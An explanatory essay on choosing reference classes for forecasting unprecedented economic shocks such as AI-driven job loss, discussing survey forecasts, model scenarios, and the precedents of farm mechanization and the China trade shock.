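# Choosing and disputing reference classes for unprecedented economic shocks

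## What a reference class is and why a new kind of shock strains it

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the case at hand. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred within that set. Insurers and hospitals routinely forecast this way, usually with thousands of cases to count. Choosing a reference class is harder for a large economic shock, such as the job losses that advanced AI might cause, because hardly any past episodes closely resemble it, and forecasters disagree about the few that do.

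Suppose somebody asks whether the Renzettis, a family the forecaster has never met, keep a pet. Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) reproduces this example from Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*. The forecaster starts from the share of American households that own a pet, 62%, and only then adjusts it for details about the Renzettis, lowering it if, for example, a child is allergic. Starting from the 62% means taking the outside view, which is forecasting from the record of similar cases. Reasoning from the allergic child, or from anything else about this particular family, is the inside view.

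Most people start with the inside view, which makes their predictions less accurate. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which psychology students predicted when they would finish their honors theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than predicted, and 70% took longer than their own "realistic" estimate.

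### Where the method came from

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) gave the first account of why planners underestimate how long projects take and how to correct for it. A building opens on time only if no strike, late delivery or freak weather delays it. Each of these is unlikely, but the chance of at least one happening may be substantial, and a planner who thinks hard about the particular building tends to overlook that combined chance. Kahneman and Tversky proposed asking how long similar projects usually take.

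They also supplied the arithmetic for combining the two views. An editor has a hunch that a novel will sell 12,000 copies, while books in its category sell 4,000 on average. The editor reckons that, given two manuscripts, he would pick the better seller 80% of the time. Twice 0.8, minus 1, is 0.6, which serves as a rough stand-in for the correlation between his predictions and actual sales. The corrected forecast keeps 60% of the distance between the average and the hunch:

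4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

An editor whose picks were no better than a coin flip would get a factor of zero and should forecast 4,000 for every book.

The calculation depends on the 4,000 figure, which in turn depends on which books the editor counts. Kahneman and Tversky noted that the widest class, say all hard-cover novels, has the best statistics but mixes very different books. Books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but the new book's sales may fall outside the range of that author's earlier ones. They thought books on the same topic might be the best compromise here, but did not discuss the choice further. They also warned that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure.

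The best-known illustration is a mistake Kahneman shared in. *Beware the ‘inside view’*, an excerpt from his 2011 book, describes his team's work on a high-school curriculum on decision making in Israel in the 1970s. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years, though he had made one of the optimistic guesses himself minutes earlier. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years, and nobody ever used the textbook.

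Dan Lovallo and Kahneman retold the story in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2003, and it has since become the standard example used to promote the outside view. It is weak evidence. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast "surely a fluke", and the base rate came from one man's memory. The rate also differs between tellings. An earlier version, which the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces, gives even odds of failure.

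The method got proper data in infrastructure planning. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) sets out three steps. The planner picks a class of finished projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, then establishes the distribution of outcomes in that class, and finally finds where the new project belongs in that distribution. Of the 172 completed British road schemes in Flyvbjerg's data, four in five had cost overruns of 32% or less. A planner with a £100 million estimate who will accept a one-in-five risk of exceeding the budget should therefore budget £132 million.

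The UK Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004, and reviewers soon applied it to a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated the cost at about £320 million, including an allowance for optimism. The reviewers took the £255 million base cost, added 57% based on the record of past rail projects, and arrived at £400 million. One could dispute the details, but hardly the choice of class, because Flyvbjerg's team had a good number of finished projects, measured the same quantity in each, and used statistical tests to check that the projects within a category carried similar risks.

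### One event, several classes

Choosing a reference class can be difficult even for a familiar kind of project. Suppose a city council plans a tunnel under a river for both a road and a tram line, and wants to know the chance that the cost will exceed the estimate by more than 40%. By Flyvbjerg's figures, about half of rail projects go over by that much. The share is between one in five and one in two for bridges and tunnels, and between one in ten and one in five for roads. The crossing belongs to all three classes. The council could price the parts separately, but they share a site and a timetable, and probably the same delays.

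This is the reference class problem. One event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and nothing in the event itself determines which to use. The base rates can differ far more than they do for the tunnel. In the comments under David Manheim's *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), a forecaster describes a dispute over whether Ghislaine Maxwell, then in jail awaiting trial, would live to the end of 2020. One side started from actuarial tables for 58-year-old American women, which gave a 0.3% risk of death, and thought 10% implausibly high. The other side replied that natural death made up hardly any of the risk in her case. Neither side had made an arithmetic mistake, but the two figures differ by a factor of more than thirty.

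Philosophers faced this problem long before forecasters did. In the nineteenth century, John Venn held that a probability is just a proportion within a class, which raises the question of which class to use. In 1949, Hans Reichenbach answered, roughly, that it should be the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Alan Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, shows how little a proportion alone can mean. He belongs to the class consisting of himself, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle on Santa Monica Beach and Mount Everest. Half of its members are under seven feet tall, but nobody would conclude that he has a 50% chance of being under seven feet.

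Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem arises for the frequency definition of probability and also for its rivals, at least those informative enough to guide anyone's reasoning. He divides the problem into two parts. The metaphysical part, what the probability of an event really is, goes away once one accepts that every probability is relative to some condition. He concedes that the other part, which condition should guide one's beliefs, remains. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, makes a similar point with a medical case. Doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably because they had classed her as a woman with a particular gene mutation. Other doctors might have used other categories and given her a different number.

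People dispute the choice of reference class when the stakes are high and few classes are available. In October 2005 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about forecasts of AI on a mailing list. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, held that an outside view needs cases that are close to independent draws from one distribution, and that no past situations come near that for AI. He added that people who use analogies have usually decided on the result beforehand. Hanson (2005) replied in the same thread that many useful comparisons don't need such a strict condition, and proposed using the class of occasions when somebody predicted an event and said that nothing else was like it. Such a class exists, but getting a number from it requires counting how many of those predictions came true, and the count will depend on whose predictions are included.

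Yudkowsky later called the contest "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with the class that suits it. His example in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) is AI that improves itself. One blogger had classed it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had a success rate of zero. Hanson classed it with jumps in the rate of growth, such as farming and industry, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky's own candidates were the origin of life and the arrival of human design, after which nothing went on as before. He complains that whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterward that it resembled their class all along.

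Yudkowsky accepts the outside view in some cases. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, and when asked, they remembered finishing earlier essays one day before the deadline too. Yudkowsky is content to predict from that record alone, because each new essay is the same kind of task as the earlier ones. Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to stop the argument, and that what matters is how well grounded each side's categories are. That seems right, but it means the dispute is now about causes. Yudkowsky prefers to reason directly about causes, but by his own account this yields only weak and vague predictions, which are of little use to a finance ministry that needs a probability.

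Manheim's essay helps explain why disputes over reference classes are hard to settle. Every reference class comes from someone's model of the world. To estimate how long Kim Jong Un will live, a demographer might use the life expectancy of North Korean men, which is 68. A family doctor might consider that his brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. A political scientist might choose dictators of small nuclear powers who saw what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons program, a class with one member. Manheim is a superforecaster, meaning someone with a top record in forecasting tournaments or on forecasting platforms. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) credits superforecasters with "consistent accuracy in making probabilistic predictions". They are trained to start from a base rate, and Manheim advises consulting several reference classes when they conflict.

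### Unprecedented in what respect

Any event is unique if a forecaster describes it in enough detail, so calling a shock "unprecedented" means little unless the forecaster also specifies the variable, place, size and speed.

The US labor force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, is about 62%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarizes a survey of economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the general public, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026. The economists expected participation to stay close to its trend up to 2030. However, the experts forecast that it would fall to 55% by 2050 if AI progressed very rapidly. The modern US series starts in 1948 and has never gone below 58%, so 55% would be a record low.

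A fall in US labor force participation to 55% has precedents if one of the terms changes. Participation among American men has fallen by nearly twenty points since 1948, and Italy's overall rate has been around 50% for years. A decline of seven points in about 25 years is also slow compared with the spring of 2020, when the US rate dropped three points in two months. Single sectors such as farming, coal mining and textiles have lost most of their workers. A forecaster who asks about 55% for the whole country will find no precedents, while one who asks about a single sector will find many, though both may have the same future in mind.

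An empty reference class is a problem because it gives a base rate of zero, which is seldom a sensible forecast. Kahneman and Tversky admitted that their correction would almost never predict an outcome beyond all previous values. They argued that trying to predict the rare exceptions would raise many false alarms. That argument is reasonable for a publisher with hundreds of titles but weaker for a government facing a single shock. Flyvbjerg concedes the same limit and adds that a good class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies.

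The usual example is the Soviet collapse, which the LessWrong post *Meta question here: why does reference-class forecasting work at all?* cites as an event that had a low probability under the relevant reference classes. In a reply, one commenter recalls that people in the intelligence community in the late 1980s gave the Soviet Union five years, or ten at most. That recollection came after the collapse, and it doesn't show how many other regimes the same people had written off too early.

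Kahneman and Tversky suggested that when a reference class is empty, forecasters can change the quantity they are predicting. Even if the costs of two new technologies can't be compared, the percentages by which they exceeded their budgets can be. Forecasters of AI's effects also change the quantity when they replace "jobs lost to AI" with "jobs lost when machines take over a sector's work", which has many past cases. But this assumes that the new cause will behave like the old ones, which is an inside-view judgment. Informed people disagree about that judgment, so the result is a contested class, meaning one whose relevance they dispute.

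The dispute over AI keeps returning to a short list of precedents, single past episodes that somebody proposes as members of the class. Four of them are episodes of loss:

- Farm mechanization moved most American workers off the land over several generations, while total employment grew.
- Deindustrialization emptied factories within a decade or two, and some of the towns around them never recovered.
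- The end of the Soviet economy brought down output across a whole country in a few years, for reasons that were political as much as economic.
- Hyperinflation has destroyed savings and wages within months, with no new technology involved.

Against these, forecasters who expect a boom set three episodes of growth. The first two are general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies that most of the economy ends up using:

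- Electrification raised factory productivity, but only after owners had spent decades rebuilding their plants around electric motors.
- Computers filled offices for some twenty years before US productivity growth picked up, and the pickup lasted about a decade.
- The Industrial Revolution raised the long-run growth rate itself, slowly at first and then for good.

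## Fixing the outcome, the horizon and the scenario first

Besides an outcome, a forecast needs a date and an assumption about AI. People who argue over whether AI is like the Industrial Revolution or the personal computer have often chosen different dates or assumptions, in which case their precedents don't conflict.

Two statements from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In March the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey in which the median economist expected US output to grow by 2.5% a year up to 2030, barely faster than in the past five years. In July more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed "We Must Act Now", an open letter organized by Stanford University's digital economy lab. According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), they warned of a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution,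 but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame".

The letter and the 2.5% forecast can both be right. The signatories wrote that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years and that this "could" transform the economy, and they attached no probability to either. The 2.5% covers only the years up to 2030. It is also an unconditional forecast, meaning that it averages over all AI scenarios, including those in which little changes. Somebody who gives a transformation a one-in-ten chance by 2036 could consistently sign the letter and forecast 2.5%.

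### Five groups, three scenarios

The Institute's survey is useful here because it has separate questions about AI and the economy. The respondents were 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 from AI policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The researchers mostly merge the company and policy people into one group of 52 "AI experts". Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the questions and wrote a rationale for each number.

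Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- Under slow progress, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- Under moderate progress, it can handle nearly all such jobs that would take five days, and robo-taxis can drive wherever people can.
- Under rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

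A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable at it as people are now. The descriptions did not specify how many firms would use the systems, and the researchers told respondents that regulation or awkward integration could delay adoption. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% probability, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress the lowest probability, just under 13%.

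Respondents then forecast labor force participation, growth in GDP (the value of everything the economy produces) and other quantities for 2030 and 2050, once unconditionally and once assuming each scenario (a conditional forecast). Each cell below gives the group's median unconditional forecast, then its median forecast under rapid progress. Growth is the yearly average over the five years before the date, and participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

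| Group | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 61.0% / 59.1% | 58.3% / 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 61.1% / 60.0% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 62.0% / 59.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 62.0% / 60.6% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

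The groups hardly differ on growth up to 2030. Even the AI experts' 5.3%, the largest growth figure in the table, is far below the 30% a year that some theorists of explosive growth have discussed. The economists' 3.5% has recent precedents. The US last exceeded that rate over a whole decade in 1992–2001, and growth averaged about 4% from 1951 to 1973.

The job losses implied by the participation forecasts depend on the baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes about ten million lost jobs to AI by 2050 in the rapid scenario. It subtracts the 55.0% participation rate that economists expect under rapid progress from their median forecast of 59.2% under slow progress, where AI should matter little. The difference of 4.2 points, applied to 270 million American adults, is about 11 million people, which the researchers round down. But the Congressional Budget Office projects a rate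 of about 62% in 2050, and against that baseline the same 55% would mean about 19 million fewer workers. Most economists in the survey evidently expect participation to fall by about three points with little contribution from AI, while the Budget Office doesn't. A forecaster looking for precedents has to know whether to look for a seven-point fall from all causes or a four-point fall from AI alone.

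The medians also don't show how uncertain the economists were. For 2050 under rapid progress, their typical 80% range for participation ran from 45.5% to 61%. When the researchers averaged the economists' full probability distributions into one, it gave roughly a one-in-seven chance of participation below 45%. An economist could give the median answer of 55% and still think it quite possible that tens of millions more people would leave the workforce.

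### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about its effects

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham reviewed forecasts of AI and growth and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". If he is right, forecasters would gain little from arguing over economic precedents and should argue about benchmarks instead. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this claim by splitting the variance of the forecasts (their average squared distance from the mean) into parts, and it illustrates the method with two invented forecasters.

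Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Both allow for the same error around these figures, a standard deviation of 0.9 points under rapid progress and 0.6 otherwise. Their unconditional forecasts are:

A: 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4%

B: 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.76%

Suppose the two count equally. Rapid progress then has a probability of 25%. Average growth under rapid progress is 7.6%, closer to A's figure than to B's because A supplies four-fifths of that probability. Without rapid progress the average is 2.24%. The variance that comes from not knowing which scenario will happen is the squared gap between those averages, times the probability of each scenario:

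0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² = 5.39

The total variance is 6.05, so this accounts for 89% of it. Most of the 89% comes from each forecaster's own doubt about whether rapid progress will come, and 11 percentage points come from one forecaster putting the chance at 40% and the other at 10%. Their different growth forecasts within each scenario (8% against 6%, and 2% against 2.4%) account for only 3% of the total. A and B therefore disagree mainly about AI, as Cunningham would expect.

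The real economists came out very differently. These are the shares of variance for growth up to 2030:

| Source of variance | A and B | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement over how likely rapid progress is | 11% | 0.3% |
| Disagreement over growth in a given scenario | 3% | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's doubt about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% |
| Each forecaster's doubt about growth in a given scenario | 8% | 78.7% |

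The economists' disagreement over AI's effects was about fifty times as large as their disagreement over its capabilities. The remaining 84% of the spread is each economist's own uncertainty, nearly all of it about how fast the economy would grow even if they knew which kind of AI they were getting. So most of the spread would remain even if one side won the argument over precedents and every economist adopted its view of the effects.

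Disagreement over effects matters more at longer horizons. For participation in 2050, it made up 40% of the variance among economists and 62% among AI experts, while disagreement over capabilities stayed below 1% in both groups.

The capabilities share is only 0.3% because the surveyed economists expect rapid progress to add about one point to growth, compared with more than five in the example. When two scenarios lead to nearly the same growth rate, disagreement about which will happen matters little. The economists believe that even very capable AI would change growth only modestly, and they often justified this by how slowly earlier technologies spread. The finding can't show that they are right, and if the true gap is closer to five points, disagreement about capabilities would matter a great deal.

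The researchers had error ranges only for the unconditional forecast and for rapid progress, so they merged the slow and moderate scenarios. As a result, an economist who is sure of slow progress and one who is sure of moderate progress are counted as partly disagreeing about effects. But the median growth forecasts for those two scenarios, 2.0% and 2.6%, are only 0.6 percentage points apart. A rough calculation suggests that separating them would shift one or two percent of the variance, which would not change the main result.

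### Who answered, and when

The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey. AI companies were the hardest to reach, and more than 2,200 invitations, counting duplicates, produced 30 completed surveys. Only two of the 69 economists came from the pool of well-known names that included Nobel laureates. The researchers reweighted the economists by experience and continent, but weighting can't correct for opinions that made people more or less willing to spend eight hours on the questions.

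Each scenario also combined cognitive and physical work, so two people who both imagined "rapid progress" may have had different machines in mind, and some of the 16% may be disagreement about capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, toward faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. That is reassuring about the decomposition but less so about the medians, because if many respondents assumed slower progress in robotics, their "rapid progress" forecasts are for a milder scenario than the one described.

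The survey displayed historical data prominently beside each question, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have anchored the answers. In effect, the designers chose every respondent's starting reference class, which was the recent history of the US series in question.

AI has also advanced since the survey closed in February 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main exception, and they had been only a little too optimistic. These findings concern capabilities, not GDP, but they suggest that 14% was too low for the rapid scenario.

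The Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its February 2026 wave used a shorter version of the same questions. The median LEAP economist thought rapid progress was twice as likely as the median economist in the main survey did (20% against 10%), but forecast lower growth in that scenario by 2030 (3.0% against 3.3%). The samples differ, so the comparison is loose.

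Conditional forecasts let a reader update the old survey without repeating it. Suppose that later advances have raised the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50%. With a gap of about one percentage point between the growth forecasts for the scenarios, the economists' overall forecast for growth up to 2030 would rise by roughly 0.36 points, to about 2.9%. To forecast much higher growth, a forecaster would also have to raise the expected effect of rapid progress.

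Later waves of LEAP have returned to both subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports the panel's new answers to a question it was first asked in the summer of 2025. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes another wave, in which forecasters considered a doubling of GDP growth in advanced economies under rapid progress. That is a larger jump than the economists' move from 2.5% to 3.3%, but it concerns a group of countries rather than the US alone, so it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

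### Employment counts and model scenarios

Anyone can enter forecasts on Metaculus, which publishes a median that gives more weight to recent entries. On its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, the median forecast is that total US employment will be 1% above its 2025 level by 2027, 0.5% below it by 2030 and 4% below it by 2035. Metaculus compares this with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection of about 3% growth over a decade, which is around seven points higher than the 2035 forecast.

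Metaculus treats the Bureau's projection as describing a world with little or no AI, and concludes that AI explains most of the gap. That is plausible, and the platform's professional forecasters mostly write about AI in their rationales, but forecasters could also differ from the Bureau over recessions or retirement. Metaculus has asked how employment would change if AI stopped improving on benchmarks and, separately, if the economy kept growing. These are the right questions for settling whether AI explains most of the gap, and Metaculus plans to publish the answers in a later update.

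The Metaculus crowd and the Institute's economists may well be making the same forecast, although their figures measure different things. Metaculus counts the people who have jobs, whereas participation is a share of adults and includes job seekers. The economists expect participation of 61% and unemployment of 5% in 2030. If participation starts at 62.6% and unemployment at about 4%, the share of adults with a job would fall from roughly 60% to 58%. If the adult population grew by 3.2% in the meantime, total employment would fall by 0.5%, which is exactly the Metaculus figure.

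A model can also produce scenarios without assigned probabilities. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built a model that turns assumptions about AI into paths for the economy up to 2030. They say their three scenarios, called modest, substantial and extreme change, are not predictions.

At its core, the model multiplies three inputs: the share of tasks that AI can affect, how often people use it on those tasks, and how much more productive it makes the work. In the modest case, people use AI on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the economy's tasks in 2030, and it makes them about 35% more productive. In the extreme case, they use it on 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, and it more than doubles productivity on those tasks. Each input is roughly three times as large in the extreme case, and together they raise the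 gain in GDP over a path without AI by a factor of twenty, from 1.6% to 32.4%.

In the year leading up to 2030, GDP grows by 2.4% in the model's modest case, 5.4% in the substantial one and 15.4% in the extreme one. The last two figures are well above the surveyed economists' 3.3% under rapid progress. Part of the gap is arithmetic, because the economists gave a five-year average and the model's growth comes late. Averaged over the six years from 2024, growth in the substantial case is about 3.4% a year, almost the same as the economists' figure, but in the extreme case it is still about 7%.

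The remaining difference is in what the scenarios assume. The survey's "rapid progress" scenario specifies what AI can do but leaves respondents to judge how quickly firms will use it. Korinek and colleagues also specify how much firms use AI in each scenario and how hard it is for displaced workers to change occupation. An economist who expects slow adoption can therefore accept their whole model and still answer 3.3% in the survey.

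Their survey of 10,980 US adults in August 2026 shows how much the form of a question matters. Instead of asking for a growth rate, they asked when AI would be able to do eight kinds of task, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. The model then worked out the growth each person's answers implied. The median was 5.3% in the year to 2030, very close to the substantial case. The public had said 2.4% a year when asked directly in the Institute's survey. Averaging closes some of that gap, but about a percentage point remains. People may not multiply their own beliefs together, or they may sensibly doubt that the pieces would combine as smoothly as they do in a model. The 5.3% also comes from only the 3,259 respondents who answered every question the model needed.

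### Which precedents each outcome calls up

Some famous precedents bear on only one outcome. Hyperinflation, for instance, is of little use in forecasting labor force participation. One Metaculus forecaster used a much less famous case, photographic film processing, to argue that displacement can take years. The number of film processing workers took from 2010 to 2015 to halve, even though digital cameras had made their trade obsolete.

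Wages show most clearly why the outcome needs a precise definition. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme case, the average wage in 2030 is 9.7% higher than it would be without AI. Wages in cognitive occupations such as management, sales and office work are 11.5% lower, and wages in all other occupations are 33.6% higher. One forecaster could cite a precedent of rising pay and another a precedent of falling pay, and both would describe the same scenario correctly. Neither work covers inflation, because the survey's outcomes do not include it and the model expresses everything in real terms.

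| Outcome | Version of the question | Figures on offer | Precedents it calls up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A point more growth, for decades | 3.5% a year by 2050 (economists, rapid progress) | Postwar boom, electrification, computers |
| Output | Double-digit growth within a few years | 15.4% in the year to 2030 (extreme case) | None at that speed; the Industrial Revolution for a lasting change in the growth rate |
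| Output | A sudden fall | No median forecast | End of the Soviet economy |
| Jobs | Share of all adults in the labor force | 55% by 2050 (economists, rapid progress) | Farm mechanization, deindustrialization |
| Jobs | Employment in one group of occupations | 21.5% fewer cognitive jobs by 2030 (extreme case) | Deindustrialization, film processing |
| Wages | Average pay | 9.7% above the no-AI path in 2030 (extreme case) | Industrial Revolution, electrification |
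| Wages | Pay of the workers AI displaces | 11.5% below the no-AI path in 2030 for cognitive work (extreme case) | Deindustrialization, including regions that lost out to Chinese imports |
| Prices | A general and rapid rise | None | Hyperinflation |
| Prices | Cheaper goods in the sectors that automate | None | Computers |

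## Precedents for gradual job loss: farm mechanization and deindustrialization

Most forecasts of job losses from AI describe a decline over ten to twenty-five years. Farm mechanization and deindustrialization in the United States had a similar time scale. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and about 2% in 2000. Manufacturing fell from 13.2% of jobs at the start of 2000 to 8.4% at the end of 2019. Optimists about AI point out that total employment grew in both periods, while pessimists point to the workers and towns that never recovered.

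### How Americans left the farm

The farm share makes more sense next to the number of workers behind it. These are rounded estimates based on the US census:

| Year | Farm share of workers | Farm workers | Other workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 40% | 12 million | 17 million |
| 1910 | 31% | 12 million | 26 million |
| 1920 | 26% | 11 million | 31 million |
| 1930 | 22% | 11 million | 38 million |
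| 1940 | 17% | 10 million | 47 million |
| 1950 | 12% | 8 million | 58 million |
| 1960 | 8% | 6 million | 68 million |

Farming's share of all workers fell by 32 percentage points in sixty years, or about half a point a year. It fell fastest between 1900 and 1910, when hardly any farmers had tractors. The number of farm workers barely changed in that decade, but the share fell because the rest of the economy added more than eight million workers. In the twenty years after 1940, the share fell half as fast as it had between 1900 and 1910, but the number of farm workers fell by more than a third. So a falling share alone doesn't show whether anybody lost a job.

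Tractors spread slowly across American farms. Fewer than 4% of farms had one in 1920, under a quarter in 1940, and about 60% by the mid-1950s. Early models were too clumsy to work between rows of growing corn or cotton, and most farmers already owned horses. AI spreads much faster in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios. In their extreme case, the share of suitable tasks on which people use AI rises from 10% in mid-2026 to 60% at the start of 2030. Tractors took about 25 years to go from 10% to 60% of farms.

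Historians have long argued over whether machines pushed workers off the land or better jobs pulled them away. Between 1900 and 1910, better jobs accounted for nearly all of the movement. The cause is harder to establish for cotton. The mechanical cotton picker went on sale in the 1940s, when a large workforce in the South, including many Black sharecropping families, still picked by hand. The agricultural economists Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed most of the drop in hand picking to rising wages outside farming rather than to the machine. On their account, pickers left for better pay, and planters bought machines because they could no longer hire enough people.

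Some people were also pushed off farms, particularly in the 1930s, when the federal government paid landowners to plant less cotton and many of them evicted their tenants. The cities had few jobs to offer. In 1932, the worst year of the Depression, more Americans moved to farms than left them. The long decline of farming was bearable when employers elsewhere were hiring and could draw workers away.

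### How economists measured the China shock

Manufacturing's share of US jobs fell by 4.8 percentage points in twenty years, about 0.24 points a year. Most of the fall came before 2010, when the share fell by closer to 0.4 points a year. Automation, trade and two recessions all contributed. Economists understand the effect of Chinese imports best, because the imports hit some places much harder than others.

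Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025), in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, attribute about a quarter of the factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2007 to trade with China, but also put the number at 1.5 to 2 million. These figures are inconsistent, because US factories lost only about 3.5 million jobs in those years, and a quarter of that is about 0.9 million. A cautious forecaster would use the whole range, 0.9 to 2 million, which is between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of total employment a year over the seven years.

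The most detailed evidence is in a handbook chapter, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), which compares commuting zones, groups of counties where most residents also work. For each industry, the chapter measures how much China's share of US sales grew between 2000 and 2007. (For manufacturing as a whole, the share rose from 2.0% to 7.9% and then stabilized.) It then averages these increases for each zone, weighting each industry by its share of local jobs, so a zone with many furniture makers scores higher than one that makes goods China did not export.

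They estimated an equation of this form for every period from 2000–2001 to 2000–2019:

change in local jobs = common trend + β × import exposure + effect of other local differences + error

The coefficient β is the extra change in jobs in a zone with one standard deviation more exposure. The other local differences include region and the share of manufacturing in 2000, so the comparison is between zones that had similar amounts of industry but made different things.

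Imports can rise for reasons unrelated to China's strength. If Americans suddenly want more furniture, both imports and local furniture jobs may grow, which would hide the damage from import competition. The economists therefore predicted each zone's exposure from Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If Chinese furniture sales surge in all of those countries, the cause is probably a change in China rather than in American tastes.

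The method measures only differences between zones. Suppose Chinese imports eliminated 5% of jobs in the most exposed zones and 3% in the least exposed. The estimate would be 2 percentage points, leaving out the 3% lost everywhere. The method would also miss any benefit that cheap imported parts brought to employers in every zone. Autor and colleagues acknowledge this limit and the possibility of spillovers between zones. A study comparing cities more and less exposed to AI would have the same limit, and it would matter more because firms everywhere can adopt AI at about the same time.

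### Places recovered and workers mostly did not

Between 2000 and 2019, manufacturing employment in a zone with one standard deviation more exposure fell by an extra 1.4% of the zone's original working-age population. That is about one in seven manufacturing workers, and the jobs did not come back. More than a third of the country's manufacturing workers lived in zones at least this exposed.

But by 2013, job growth outside manufacturing had fully made up for the lost factory jobs, and from then on, employment grew faster in the exposed zones than elsewhere. Retail, health care, schools and restaurants added the most jobs. The new jobs paid less. Almost all the lost jobs were in the top two-thirds of the earnings distribution, while about two-thirds of the overall job growth was in the bottom third.

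The share of adults with a job nevertheless stayed lower in exposed zones, because their population grew faster than their employment. For example, a hypothetical town with 1,000 adults and 600 jobs might have 1,060 adults and 620 jobs twenty years later. It has gained jobs, but the share of adults with one has fallen from 60% to 58.5%. Forecasters would record a success if they counted jobs, but probably a loss if they used labor force participation.

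Most of the new jobs went to young adults who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American job, not to the people who had lost the old jobs. Autor and colleagues found that former manufacturing workers who changed sector contributed very little to the recovery. Most of the original workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, and their pay grew more slowly. The best-paid third had caught up with similar workers elsewhere by 2019, while the lowest-paid third suffered a sharp drop in employment.

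Manufacturing workers in exposed zones also became less likely to leave than similar workers in other zones, although economists had expected workers in declining areas to look for jobs elsewhere. The change came entirely from white men. Autor and colleagues suggest several explanations, including family ties, lack of money and trouble in similar towns, but they can't say which matters most.

Over the two decades, 56% of the fall in manufacturing employment came from young people never entering the industry. Similarly, most of the people who left farming at the end of the farm era were young. In both cases, a large part of the adjustment took a generation.

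### Single occupations

An individual occupation can disappear much faster than a sector. Patrick Molgaard, the Metaculus forecaster behind the film-processing example, cited the halving of that workforce over five years as evidence that displacement is slow. That is a decline of about 13% a year, which is slow only compared with how quickly digital cameras made the work unnecessary. The five-year period also starts late, since digital cameras had been outselling film cameras in the US for several years by 2010. The whole decline therefore took longer than five years, which if anything strengthens Molgaard's point.

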